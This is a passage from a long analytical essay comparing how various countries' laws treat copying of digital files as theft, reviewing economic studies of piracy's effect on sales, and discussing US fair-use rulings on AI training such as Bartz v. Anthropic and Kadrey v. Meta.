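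The judges added in a footnote that Dixon would still have obtained property if he had copied the footage without deleting it. Copying can therefore satisfy an offence's requirement that a person obtain something, but it would not be enough for theft, which in New Zealand also requires an intention to deprive an owner permanently. Under *Dixon*, copying a file can be a serious crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years, without being theft.

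The argument about physical presence is also weak, because it shows that the bar's own copy was a material thing, but Dixon carried away a new pattern of bytes on his own USB stick. Harvey argues in *Digital Property* that the judges in *Dixon* misunderstood the technology and should have left the matter to the legislature. The English judges in *Lakeman* saw some force in the academic criticism and did not find *Dixon* helpful.

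John Cross, an American law professor, had already argued in *Trade Secrets, Confidential Information, and the Criminal Law* that judges call information "property" when they want to grant a remedy, so using that label to justify the remedy is circular. He would have them ask instead whether the information deserves protection in the circumstances. His criticism fits *Dixon* well, since the judges there began with the purpose of a computer-crime statute. It applies less to *Stewart*, where the court also relied on deprivation, which does not depend on whether the information is called property.

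### Elvis, the *Wall Street Journal* and a student who made no money

In the United States, the main case is *Dowling v. United States* (1985, reproduced on FindLaw). Paul Dowling, an Elvis Presley collector, and his partner pressed records of unreleased Presley performances without paying the owners of the songs. Dowling was convicted of copyright infringement and did not appeal those convictions. But prosecutors had also charged him under the National Stolen Property Act, a 1934 statute under which moving stolen goods across state lines carried up to ten years in prison.

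The government argued that Dowling's records were stolen goods because they contained songs he had no right to distribute, though nobody claimed that he had stolen the vinyl. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Blackmun wrote that interference with copyright "does not easily equate with theft", because an infringer does not take physical control of a copyright, "nor does he wholly deprive its owner of its use".

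The Court also relied on how cautiously Congress had punished copyright infringement. Congress first made infringement a general criminal offence in 1909, but only as a misdemeanour and only when it was wilful and for profit. It made large-scale record and film piracy a felony only in 1982. For records, the maximum sentence of five years applied to someone who made or distributed at least 1,000 copies within 180 days. Under the government's theory, prosecutors could have avoided these limits whenever enough infringing goods crossed a state line. The theory would also have covered goods that infringe patents, although Congress had set no criminal penalty for patent infringement.

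Two years later, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the same Court held that some information is property. R. Foster Winans wrote a *Wall Street Journal* column that could move share prices, and he told brokers its contents before it appeared. The *Journal* lost none of its text and published the columns as planned. The Court still upheld his convictions for mail and wire fraud, because the newspaper had a property right to keep the information to itself until publication, and Winans had deceived his employer to exploit that information.

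The two cases are compatible. Winans faced a fraud charge rather than a stolen-goods charge, he owed his employer a duty, and the information was valuable to the *Journal* partly because nobody else had it yet. Sharing the information ended that exclusivity, even though the *Journal* still had the text of the column. The Canadian judges in *Stewart* took a narrower view of secrecy, but the hotel in that case was not in the business of selling its staff list.

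Prosecutors soon tried to use fraud law against copying in general. In 1994 they charged David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He ran an online bulletin board where people exchanged commercial software such as Excel, and prosecutors put the software companies' losses at more than a million dollars. The copyright offence of the time did not apply because he had made no money. Judge Richard Stearns harshly criticised LaMacchia's conduct but dismissed the case, because LaMacchia owed the software companies no duty like the one Winans owed the *Journal*. The government's theory would also have made it a crime to copy a program for use at home.

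Congress closed the gap with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which, despite its name, amended copyright law rather than the definition of theft. Under the Act, wilful infringement can be a crime even without profit if the copies made or distributed within 180 days have a total retail value above $1,000. The Act also extended "financial gain" to include receiving other copyrighted works in exchange. Someone who did today what LaMacchia was accused of could go to prison for criminal copyright infringement.

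### The programmer whom two legal systems tried

Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system. On his last day there in 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its source code to a server in Germany. A federal jury convicted him under the National Stolen Property Act and the federal trade secret statute, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In 2012 a federal appeals court reversed both convictions. On the stolen-property charge, it followed *Dowling* and held that source code sent over the internet is not "goods". Goldman still had its code, and Aleynikov had taken no physical object.

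New York prosecutors then charged him under state law. One charge was for making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material with intent to appropriate its use, which the penal code lists among offences "relating to theft". A jury convicted him, the trial judge threw out the verdict, an appeals court reinstated it, and in 2018 the state's highest court upheld that decision. It reasoned that the copy was tangible because the code took up physical space on the German server's hard drive.

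The two results are consistent because the federal statute required stolen goods, while the New York offence required a copy. The argument that a file is physical is more convincing here than in *Dixon*, because New York had made producing the copy a crime, so it didn't matter that the new copy had never belonged to Goldman.

Some states have gone further and named data in their definitions of property. New York's definition for theft offences includes "computer data" and "computer program", and under Virginia's code both can be the subject of larceny, whether tangible or not. These statutes establish that data can be property, but they don't necessarily settle whether someone who copies it has the intent required for theft. New York's larceny offence still requires an intent to deprive the owner or to appropriate the property, and a prosecutor would have to explain how that fits someone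 who leaves the original in place.

Security Boulevard's commentary *It’s Not the Computer, Stupid. It’s the Information in It* criticises two federal indictments from 2026 for treating misuse of information as theft. One accuses Van Dyke, a member of the US Army, of using inside knowledge of an American raid targeting Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, to bet on the prediction market Polymarket. The government reportedly asserts that "all information" he had access to is its property. The commentary objects that this would cover a soldier's remark about the weather. The wording closely resembles the standard secrecy agreement for people with security clearances, but that agreement refers to classified information. Prosecutors hardly need such a broad claim, since under *Carpenter* betraying an employer's secrets can already be a crime.

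The other indictment charges the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation that tracks extremist groups. It alleges that an informant "stole 25 boxes of documents" from a violent extremist organisation, copied them and returned them, and that the information was later published. The informant allegedly left the owner without the boxes until they were returned, so Security Boulevard's description of this as copying rather than classical theft seems too simple. Whether taking papers temporarily is theft depends on the statute, as the Liverpool exam case showed, but that question concerns the paper rather than the information on it.

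### France, Germany and the Netherlands

French law defines theft as the fraudulent taking of a thing that belongs to someone else. The definition does not mention permanent deprivation, which makes it easier to apply to copying. In 1979, the same year as *Oxford v Moss*, France's highest criminal court considered the case of an employee of the computer maker Logabax who had photocopied company papers for his own purposes. It held that he had taken the originals for as long as the copying lasted.

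France's highest court applied the offence of theft to downloads in 2015. Olivier Laurelli, a blogger known as Bluetouff, had used a Google search to find thousands of documents on the server of a French public health agency, which had left them exposed by mistake. He downloaded about eight gigabytes. While browsing further, he reached a login page and realised that the site was meant to be private, but he stayed. The trial court acquitted him. The Paris appeal court convicted him of fraudulently remaining in a computer system and of stealing the files, and fined him 3,000 euros. The highest court upheld both convictions, even though the agency still had every document.

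By then the legislature had created a more fitting offence. Since November 2014, the French penal code has expressly punished people who fraudulently extract, copy, hold or pass on data from a computer system. This describes what Laurelli did without treating the agency as if it had lost its files. Theft law remained in use, however, and in 2017 the court upheld another theft conviction over letters copied from a law firm's shared network.

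Germany took the opposite approach. Theft there requires a movable thing, which means a physical object. In the 1890s German courts held that electricity did not qualify, so in 1900 the legislature made taking it a separate offence. It later created separate offences for data as well. Section 202a of the criminal code sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for gaining access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection, and another section covers deleting or altering data. Laurelli would probably not have been convicted under section 202a, because he reached the data through Google without overcoming any protection.

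Dutch judges have looked at what the victim loses. In 1921 the Netherlands' highest court held that a person could steal electricity. In 1996 it held that computer data were not a good that could be stolen, because a person does not necessarily lose data when somebody else gets them. In 2012 it upheld the conviction of a youth who, with an accomplice, had beaten and threatened a 13-year-old boy until he handed over a mask and an amulet in *RuneScape*. The items were also data, but the boy no longer had them. The English judges in *Lakeman* thought it would be "surprising and unsatisfactory" if the same attack could not count as robbery in England.

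### China's two possible charges

Chinese prosecutors often have to choose between two articles of the Criminal Law. Article 264 punishes theft of public or private property with up to life imprisonment. Article 285 includes an offence, added in 2009, for illegally obtaining data from a computer system, which carries up to seven years in prison. The data offence fits copying better because it does not require the owner to lose anything.

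The choice is harder for virtual property such as game currency and cryptocurrency. The owner loses it when it is taken, which suggests theft, but it also consists of data. Courts have used both articles. Theft penalties depend largely on value, so the court must value items that may have no official market. The data offence avoids part of that problem but treats the loss of someone's savings mainly as a breach of computer security.

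Two model cases that China's top prosecution office published in 2017 suggest a sensible distinction between taking something away from its owner and copying it. In one, a man who transferred another person's internet domain name to himself was guilty of theft. In the other, people who used an employee's login to download and sell a company's internal data were guilty of the data offence. The domain name's owner lost it, since only one person can control a domain name at a time, whereas the company still had its data.

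### A property right against losing data

These cases mostly concern people who gained a copy, but the American law professors Grimmelmann and Mulligan argue in *Data Property* that the law neglects people who lose theirs. Their main example is Kyle Goodwin, who filmed sports events and kept backups on the file-sharing site MegaUpload. In January 2012 American authorities had its servers disconnected in a copyright case. Goodwin's hard drive had crashed at about the same time, so he could no longer reach his videos. Copyright did not help him, because it gives an author no right to stop others from deleting a work or to make them return it.

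Under Grimmelmann and Mulligan's proposal, a person possesses data when she controls at least one copy of it, even on someone else's machine. The law would protect her against loss of the data and interference with her use of it. It would give her no rights over copies that other people hold, although copyright might. A hacker who encrypts a photographer's only copies would therefore violate her data property, but someone who merely has another copy of the pictures would not.

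The proposal is aimed first at civil law, where American courts disagree about conversion, the civil wrong of treating another person's property as one's own. New York's highest court held in 2007 that a conversion claim can cover electronic records, but courts applying the law of Texas, Tennessee and Georgia have declined to follow it. Courts also disagree about whether copying records can be conversion if the claimant still has them. In 2011 a federal court in Washington state let such a claim go ahead, while a North Carolina court held in 2017 that the claimant must have lost access to the records.

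North Carolina's answer is better because it separates losing data from losing control over who else has it. Grimmelmann and Mulligan admit that the word "property" may encourage people to demand much broader rights. They keep it because courts already decide these cases in terms of property, and because concepts such as possession and title are ready to use. The right they propose would also fit the definition of theft better than any copying case does, since a person who deliberately destroys someone's only copy intends to deprive her of it.

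| Country | Can copying a file, without taking or deleting the original, be theft? | Other offences that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Almost certainly not (*Oxford v Moss*, *Lakeman*) | Computer misuse; criminal copyright infringement |
| Canada | No, for confidential information (*Stewart*) | Unauthorised computer use; trade secret and copyright offences |
| New Zealand | Probably not; files are property under a computer-crime provision (*Dixon*) | Dishonest computer access; taking trade secrets |
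| United States, federal law | Not under the stolen-property statute (*Dowling*, *Aleynikov*) | Fraud, if the copier deceives the holder of a secret; criminal copyright infringement; trade secret theft |
| New York | Uncertain; data is property, but larceny has further elements | Copying secret scientific material (*Aleynikov*) |
| France | Yes (*Bluetouff*) | Extracting or copying data from a computer system |
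| Germany | No; theft requires a physical thing | Gaining access to protected data |
| Netherlands | No, if the holder keeps the data | Computer intrusion |
| China | Unlikely; prosecutors have a separate data offence | Illegally obtaining computer data (Article 285) |

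## What do owners lose when their work is copied, and do people see it as stealing?

Copying an album without permission leaves the owner's copy in place, but the owner may still lose money. The loss is the number of unauthorised copies, times the share that replaced a sale, times what the owner would have earned on each sale after costs. Suppose people make 10,000 unauthorised copies of an album that earns its label 10 per sale after costs. If one copy in five replaced a purchase, the label loses 20,000. Counting every copy as a lost sale would put the loss at 100,000.

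The label knows its margin, and researchers can roughly count the copies, but nobody can directly observe the share of copies that replaced a sale, because it depends on what the copiers would have done if they couldn't copy. Some would have bought the album, and others would have gone without. The net share can even be negative, because some people discover a band through a copied song and then pay for its records.

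### German school holidays and American record sales

Comparing people who copy music with people who don't gives a misleading estimate of lost sales, because keen listeners tend to copy more and buy more. Comparing albums has the same problem, since popular ones are both copied and bought more. Economists therefore look for an outside event that changes how much people copy but does not otherwise affect how much they buy.

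Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, found that file sharing had an effect on US album sales that they could not distinguish from zero. They obtained 17 weeks of logs from two file-sharing servers in late 2002, covering 1.75 million downloads, and matched the American downloads to weekly US sales of 680 albums. German students supplied many of the files that Americans downloaded, so American downloads became faster and more numerous during German school holidays. Those holidays should not affect Americans' interest in buying CDs, so the economists could attribute any matching dip in US sales to the copying. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, which was 3% of sales and less than a third of the decline in 2002.

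The economist Stan Liebowitz criticized this method in *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016). He calculated that German holidays added less than 0.2% to the files available to Americans, far too little to measurably affect their copying. He also complained that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had never released their download data. In their reply, *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (2016), they said that Liebowitz had wrongly left out German students over 17 and children under 12, and that his figures came from a survey question that did not measure file-sharing. They answered most of his points, but other researchers cannot check their result because the data is private.

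Liebowitz's own estimate is much higher. He compared 99 American cities between 1998 and 2003 and concluded that file-sharing had caused the entire decline in record sales (Liebowitz 2008). He had no data on downloads, so he used internet access as a stand-in and subtracted an estimate of the time the internet took from other entertainment. His result depends heavily on that subtraction. In a later review, *The Metric is the Message*, he converted other economists' results to a common measure and found that most of them also implied file-sharing explained the whole decline.

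Copying can cause large losses even if only a small share of copies replace a sale. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf cite a survey of American college students by Rob and Waldfogel, in which five downloaded albums replaced one CD. They also report that American households were swapping more than 300 million files a month by the mid-2000s. If all of these were songs, at twelve to an album, that would be about 300 million albums a year and 60 million lost sales. Annual CD shipments fell by about 235 million between 2000 and 2005, so on these rough assumptions copying would explain about a quarter of the fall. But students are not typical buyers, and the same survey found no effect on the biggest hits.

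### The European Commission's unpublished study

The European Commission paid for a broader study by van der Ende, Poort and colleagues (2015), *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU*. They surveyed nearly 30,000 internet users in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden in autumn 2014. About half of the adults and 72% of those aged 14 to 17 had downloaded or streamed something illegally. According to Reda, then a member of the European Parliament, the study cost €360,000 and the Commission did not publish it until he obtained a copy.

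| Content | Lawful purchases or views lost per 100 unauthorised ones | Copiers willing to pay the market price for their last copy |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0 | 51% |
| Films and TV series | 27 | 21% |
| Books | 38 | 66% |
| Games | A gain of 24 | 55% |
| Recent top films, first viewing | 40 | Not asked separately |

Only the estimate for recent top films is statistically reliable. The researchers asked which of 100 successful films from the past three years each person had seen, and how, so they could compare the same person's habits from year to year. If someone watched five films legally and five illegally in one year, and ten illegally in another, the extra five illegal viewings had probably replaced legal ones. This method accounts for some people liking films more than others. The researchers estimated the loss on these films at about 5% of sales.

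The other estimates are much less reliable. Heavy users could not remember how much they had consumed and gave round numbers such as 50 or 100. The estimate of zero for music also combines two effects, since people who copied seemed to buy fewer recordings but go to more concerts. Van der Ende and colleagues stressed that failing to find a reliable effect does not prove there is none, which limits the study's use as evidence against copyright enforcement.

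Reviews of the research have not produced a single answer either. Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2015), in *Friends or foes?*, combined the available estimates and could not rule out that copying has no effect on sales. CREATe, a British centre for research on copyright, notes that most studies that find losses put them well below one lost sale per copy. The same three economists later ran a year-long experiment, described in *Internet piracy and book sales* (2024). An agency removed every unauthorised copy it found online for half of the books, and only recorded the copies it found for the other half. The removals reduced copying but made no difference to legal sales.

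An experiment is better evidence than a survey, so publishers have less reason to worry about ordinary readers' copying than the figure of 38 in the table suggests. Film studios have more reason to worry, at least about copying of new releases. But no study supports counting every copy as a lost sale.

### A printed book, a file and a seat in a lecture

Many modern theft statutes treat all kinds of property alike and set the punishment mainly by value. Green and Kugler (2010), in *Community Perceptions of Theft Seriousness*, challenged this approach by asking how people judge different kinds of taking. Gray and Jones (2013), in *In Defense of Specialized Theft Statutes*, summarise the results that Green later presented in a book. Green asked 172 new law students at Rutgers University in New Jersey about four ways of getting a $50 exam-preparation course without paying. The offender could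 take the printed book, download an electronic copy, sneak into a lecture with empty seats, or sneak into a full one and keep out a paying customer.

Of these students, 56% thought taking the printed book was worse than downloading the file, and 41% saw no difference. They judged taking a seat in a full hall worse than taking one in a half-empty hall, which suggests that they cared whether someone else went without. But that cannot have been their only concern, because most thought taking the book was worse than taking a seat in the full hall, although both deprive someone of something. They also thought downloading the file was worse than taking a seat in the half-empty hall, although neither deprives anyone of anything.

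The students were at the start of their training, so they were probably not repeating legal doctrine. But they were a small group at one American university, and all had chosen to study law. They compared how blameworthy the acts were, so the results do not show that they thought downloading was acceptable. A large minority thought downloading was just as bad as taking the book.

Psychologists at the University of Nebraska found a wider gap between attitudes to shoplifting and downloading among 200 students, as Wolchover reports in *Illegal Downloading Is OK, College Kids Say*. Most of the students thought it wrong to shoplift CDs, and their moral views, sense of duty to obey the law, family and friends, and fear of getting caught all discouraged them from doing it. Most did not report the same influences on downloading music. The lead researcher, Twila Wingrove, nevertheless called both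 acts "forms of theft". The survey covered students on one campus, whose friends commonly downloaded music, so it is weak evidence of how older people or musicians see the practice.

In *Stealing is Stealing*, Babb tried to avoid this reliance on American students by recruiting 589 people from several parts of the world. Each person was randomly assigned one of four stories about someone who took music or software, either physically or online. Participants then rated how criminal the act was. Babb expected South Asians to judge illegal downloading more harshly than North Americans, and women more harshly than men. Random assignment can isolate the effect of the story but not that of nationality, since South Asians and North Americans who volunteer for online research may also differ in age, income or education.

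### Should the law follow these judgements?

Stuart Green thinks legislators should take such judgements seriously. In an essay on the prosecution of the file-sharing site Megaupload, he argues that people have always understood theft as a transfer in which the thief gains what the owner loses. He does not think a lost payment can count as the thing stolen, because nobody knows whether the copier would have paid, and calling the payment stolen assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

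Green's larger argument, in Public Ethics Radio's *Stuart Green on Property Law* (2012), is that people obey the law mainly because they think it is right, and only partly because they fear punishment. He says that when the law condemns something most people consider minor, they lose respect for the law. He thinks this has happened with some drug laws. Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig similarly suggest in *The Disutility of Injustice* (2010) that punishing people as they deserve may be the best way to control crime. Green still wants creators to be paid, but he would have the law call downloading "unauthorised use" or "misappropriation" and reserve prosecution for the most serious cases.

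Gray and Jones illustrate the danger with the case of Aaron Swartz, an internet activist who used MIT's network to download more than four million academic articles from JSTOR, a subscription archive. JSTOR declined to take legal action after he returned the files. Federal prosecutors charged him with wire and computer fraud, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. He killed himself in 2013, before his trial. The chief prosecutor, Carmen Ortiz, had said that "stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar". Gray and Jones reject the comparison because JSTOR kept all its articles and a break-in threatens people in ways a download does not. They add that Swartz would have harmed JSTOR far more by giving the articles away on a rival site than by keeping them to himself.

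But a common opinion can be wrong. Students who download music have an obvious motive to think it harmless, and Green's interviewer, Christian Barry, pointed out that many acts that each seem trivial can together do serious damage. Green accepted that legislators should not decide the law simply by polling the public. Gray and Jones go further and argue that specialised statutes can teach people norms they have not yet fully appreciated, for example in digital commerce.

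These replies succeed against the view that downloading must be acceptable because most students say it is. They are weaker against Green, who mainly argues about what to call the offence and how severely to punish it. A person can believe that copying wrongs an author and still think "theft" is the wrong name for it.

### What AI changes

If harm is measured only by lost sales of the copied book, AI training seems to do very little. A developer that downloads a novel instead of buying it deprives the author of one sale at most, however many working copies its engineers then make. Authors worry more that readers will buy machine-written books instead of theirs, and that developers will use their work without paying for a licence.

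Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether models can write well enough to compete with human authors. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three AI models the same instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of passages without knowing their source. The writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the public thought the models wrote slightly better.

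The researchers then trained 30 separate versions of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. The writers now chose the AI passages as better written about 58% of the time and the public about 70%, and both groups also found them closer to the original author's style. Training a version and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, whereas the writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not cover the considerable work of turning raw passages into a coherent novel.

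The experiment shows that training on an author's books can produce a convincing imitation, but the models were compared only with human imitators rather than with new work by Atwood or Rushdie themselves. The readers bought nothing and did not know which passages came from a machine, so the results cannot show how many would choose an AI novel in a shop. However, the models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

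### More books, and less money for each

The number of new e-books released on Amazon each month rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. For *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 titles and found AI text in over half of the 2025 releases. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer reader ratings than comparable books without it, though the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

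Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the benefit readers got from new books, minus what they paid, by about 7% in 2025. They find no sign that AI had driven out established authors, who published more after 2023 than before. They acknowledge that studies of image markets, including one of anime and manga artists, found that human creators produced less once AI tools arrived.

Authors who publish more may still earn less from each book. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used daily sales data from a major publisher to study 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon from January 2023 to March 2026. Novels with more than a quarter of their text generated by AI made up 20% of the titles but only 11% of early revenue. Still, their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about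 20% by mid-2026.

In seven of the eight genres in this study, novels with no detected AI text earned less per book in the 90 days after release in 2025 than in 2023. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text arrived latest and revenue per book for these novels rose by 35%. This is a fairer comparison than the study's quarterly totals, in which the number of novels selling grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it began almost empty and was bound to fill up with older titles that sell slowly.

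AI books would produce that pattern if they were taking readers from human authors, but genres differ in many other ways, and average revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell. Both market studies also depend on the same company's AI detector. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that the accuracy of such tools varies sharply with how the text was produced. In the experiment with the 30 author-trained models, an earlier version of the detector caught 97% of the passages from ordinary models but only 3% of those from the author-trained ones. The detector may therefore have missed AI text in some of the novels counted as human-written.

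The data also cannot separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of copying, because a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might still have filled Amazon with romance novels. American judges disagree about whether this crowding, which lawyers call market dilution, counts as harm from copying.

### What developers pay

Licensing deals put a more direct price on training. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for three years' use, split equally between author and publisher. Earlier that year, News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That sum also covered showing current news to ChatGPT's users, so it is not the price of training alone. In 2025 Anthropic agreed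 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, or about $3,000 for each book covered. The settlement compensated for past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for the future.

All these prices per book are far higher than the cost of a single copy, but authors cannot count every unpaid fee as a loss, just as a record label cannot count every download as a lost sale. If a developer trains on 1,000 books without permission and would have licensed only 200 of them at $5,000 each, the owners have lost $1 million rather than $5 million. How many it would have licensed depends partly on the law, since a developer has little reason to pay for books it may lawfully copy for free.

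In a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, 90% of respondents said that authors should be compensated when their work is used to train AI. The respondents have a financial interest in the answer, just as students who download music do. Authors are more divided about using AI themselves. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them self-published, in which 45% used AI to help with their work. Among those who did not, more than three-quarters thought that using it was unethical.

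## When does US copyright law allow copying for AI training?

In the United States, a developer must pay for training licences only if unlicensed training infringes copyright, which usually depends on whether the training is fair use. Congress wrote the fair-use test into the Copyright Act of 1976 and has passed no special rule for AI, so judges apply that test case by case and have reached different results.

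### The four factors

Fair use is a defence, so the copier has to prove it. The judge weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The statute gives no formula for combining them, but the first and fourth usually matter most.

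The first factor depends largely on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose or character. The Supreme Court adopted this idea in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), which held that a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use even though it was commercial. In 2023 the Court limited the idea in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, and Goldsmith also licensed pictures of Prince to magazines. The Court held that Warhol's new style did not make this use transformative, because both pictures served the same purpose.

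AI developers rely most on a case about Google, which scanned more than 20 million books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use, because the search tool gave people information about the books without replacing them. The developers argue that training is similar. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in a court filing that works used in training "are not copied to be consumed or distributed" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). That is true of the copies, but unlike Google's search tool, a chatbot can write a thriller.

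The second fair use factor usually favours novelists, since copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing, but this factor rarely decides a case. Developers copy whole books, which counts against them under the third factor unless their purpose requires copying everything, as Google's did.

The fourth factor causes the most disagreement. A model might harm an author by printing passages from her book, depriving her of a licence fee, or helping other people produce competing books. Judges agree that printing passages counts as harm under this factor, but they disagree about lost fees and competing books.

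### Anthropic's training and its library

In his 23 June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup looked separately at the copies used for training, the scans of purchased books and the downloaded library. Anthropic had wanted him to treat everything it had done with the authors' books as a single use, training.

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. The authors had not alleged that any user received passages from their books. Alsup compared the models to people who read books and then write their own, and considered it unthinkable to charge people each time they recalled a book from memory. The authors also argued that the models would produce a flood of competing works. He answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well has the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition.

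The scans were also fair use. Anthropic had bought the print books and destroyed them, so each file replaced a paper copy, and the company did not share the files.

But Alsup ruled that the downloaded library was not fair use. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company had also kept files that it never intended to train on, so training could not justify the whole library. Alsup doubted that training could justify downloading books from pirate sites even if a developer deleted them straight afterwards, but he did not need to decide that. Under *Dowling*, infringing copies are not stolen goods, so his use of the word "steal" was a moral judgement.

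Authors object most to the comparison between AI training and reading. The comparison is weak because the law generally requires permission to copy a book but has never required permission to read one. A schoolchild learns from a book without copying it, so that comparison does not explain why a company that makes many copies should be excused.

Developers, by contrast, argue that if training is lawful, acquiring the books is just the first step in a lawful project. This argument is weaker for Anthropic because it also downloaded books it did not train on.

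### How the damages add up

Anthropic's liability was large because American law awards statutory damages for each work infringed, however many copies are made. The owner of a copyright registered in time can claim these damages instead of proving a loss. The award is between $750 and $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A company that copies a thousand novels once each can therefore owe a thousand awards.

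In July 2025 Alsup allowed a class action over the books that Anthropic had downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. The seven million files included many duplicates and books whose owners had not registered them in time, so the final list contained 482,460 works. Damages would have been about $362 million at $750 per work, or more than $72 billion at $150,000 per work.

The $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,100 per listed work before legal fees and required Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026, but wrongly adds that an appeals court later affirmed Alsup's decision. The settlement ended the case before any appeals court could review his fair use ruling.

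Buying one copy of every listed book at $20 each would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million, and the settlement cost more than 150 times as much. Before settling, Anthropic argued that damages on this scale would push a company to settle regardless of the merits of its case. That is a reasonable objection to combining per-work damages with a class action of this size, but Anthropic could have bought the books, as it later did with millions of others.

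Buying books protects a developer only if training on them is fair use. If a higher court rejected Judge Alsup's view that it is, the copyright owners of the purchased books could claim the same statutory damages, though they would find it harder to prove wilful infringement.

### Market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had talked to publishers about licences, then abandoned the talks and downloaded books from unauthorised collections, including Library Genesis.

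Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. Unlike Alsup, he judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training, so they did not rule out fair use. He did not rule on a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users typically upload pieces of a file as they receive it.

The result depended on market harm, which Chhabria considered the most important factor. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words from any of them. They also claimed to have lost licence fees, an argument Chhabria rejected as circular. Every copier who does not pay deprives the owner of a fee, so counting that fee would make the market-harm factor favour the owner in every case.

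Chhabria thought the authors had neglected a much better argument, market dilution. Machine-written books can reduce sales of the books the model was trained on, even if they copy nobody's sentences. He expected this to affect typical romance and spy novels more than the work of famous authors, and worried that it might keep a future Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought market dilution would often defeat a fair-use defence.

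Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had barely raised the point and had no evidence for it. He wrote that they "made the wrong arguments", and stressed that he had not ruled that Meta's training was lawful in general. The case was not a class action, so the ruling bound only these thirteen authors. Chhabria also called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", since teaching children to write does not let a single person produce countless competing books.

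Rijo describes several filings that attack the dilution theory. The usual objection is that copyright restricts copying rather than competition. A novelist who reads a hundred romances and writes a better one may take sales from their authors, but they cannot sue her for it. Chhabria answers that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the use, and that the developer's use, unlike the novelist's reading, involves copying. This fits the statute's text, which does not require the harm to come from an infringing output.

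But dilution would be hard to prove. A model trained on millions of books would write just as well without any one of them, so a single author can hardly show that copying her novel made a difference. Under *Campbell*, though, judges must consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so authors can point to the combined effect of copying all the books. They would still have to separate the effect of the copying from the effect of AI writing in general, which the studies of Amazon's book market could not do.

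Authors argue that Chhabria dismissed lost licence fees too quickly in *Kadrey*. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied articles from scientific journals. The court avoided the circularity by counting lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers were already selling licences for photocopying then, and by 2025 they were also selling licences for AI training. Chhabria's objection is therefore weaker than it would have been a few years earlier, but it still has some force, since a developer may buy a licence only because it fears losing in court.

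### A rival built from Westlaw's headnotes

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes a decision of 29 September 2026 as the first ruling on AI training by an American appeals court. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that adds headnotes to court opinions. Each headnote is a short summary of one legal point, linked to the passage it comes from. Nobody holds copyright in the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

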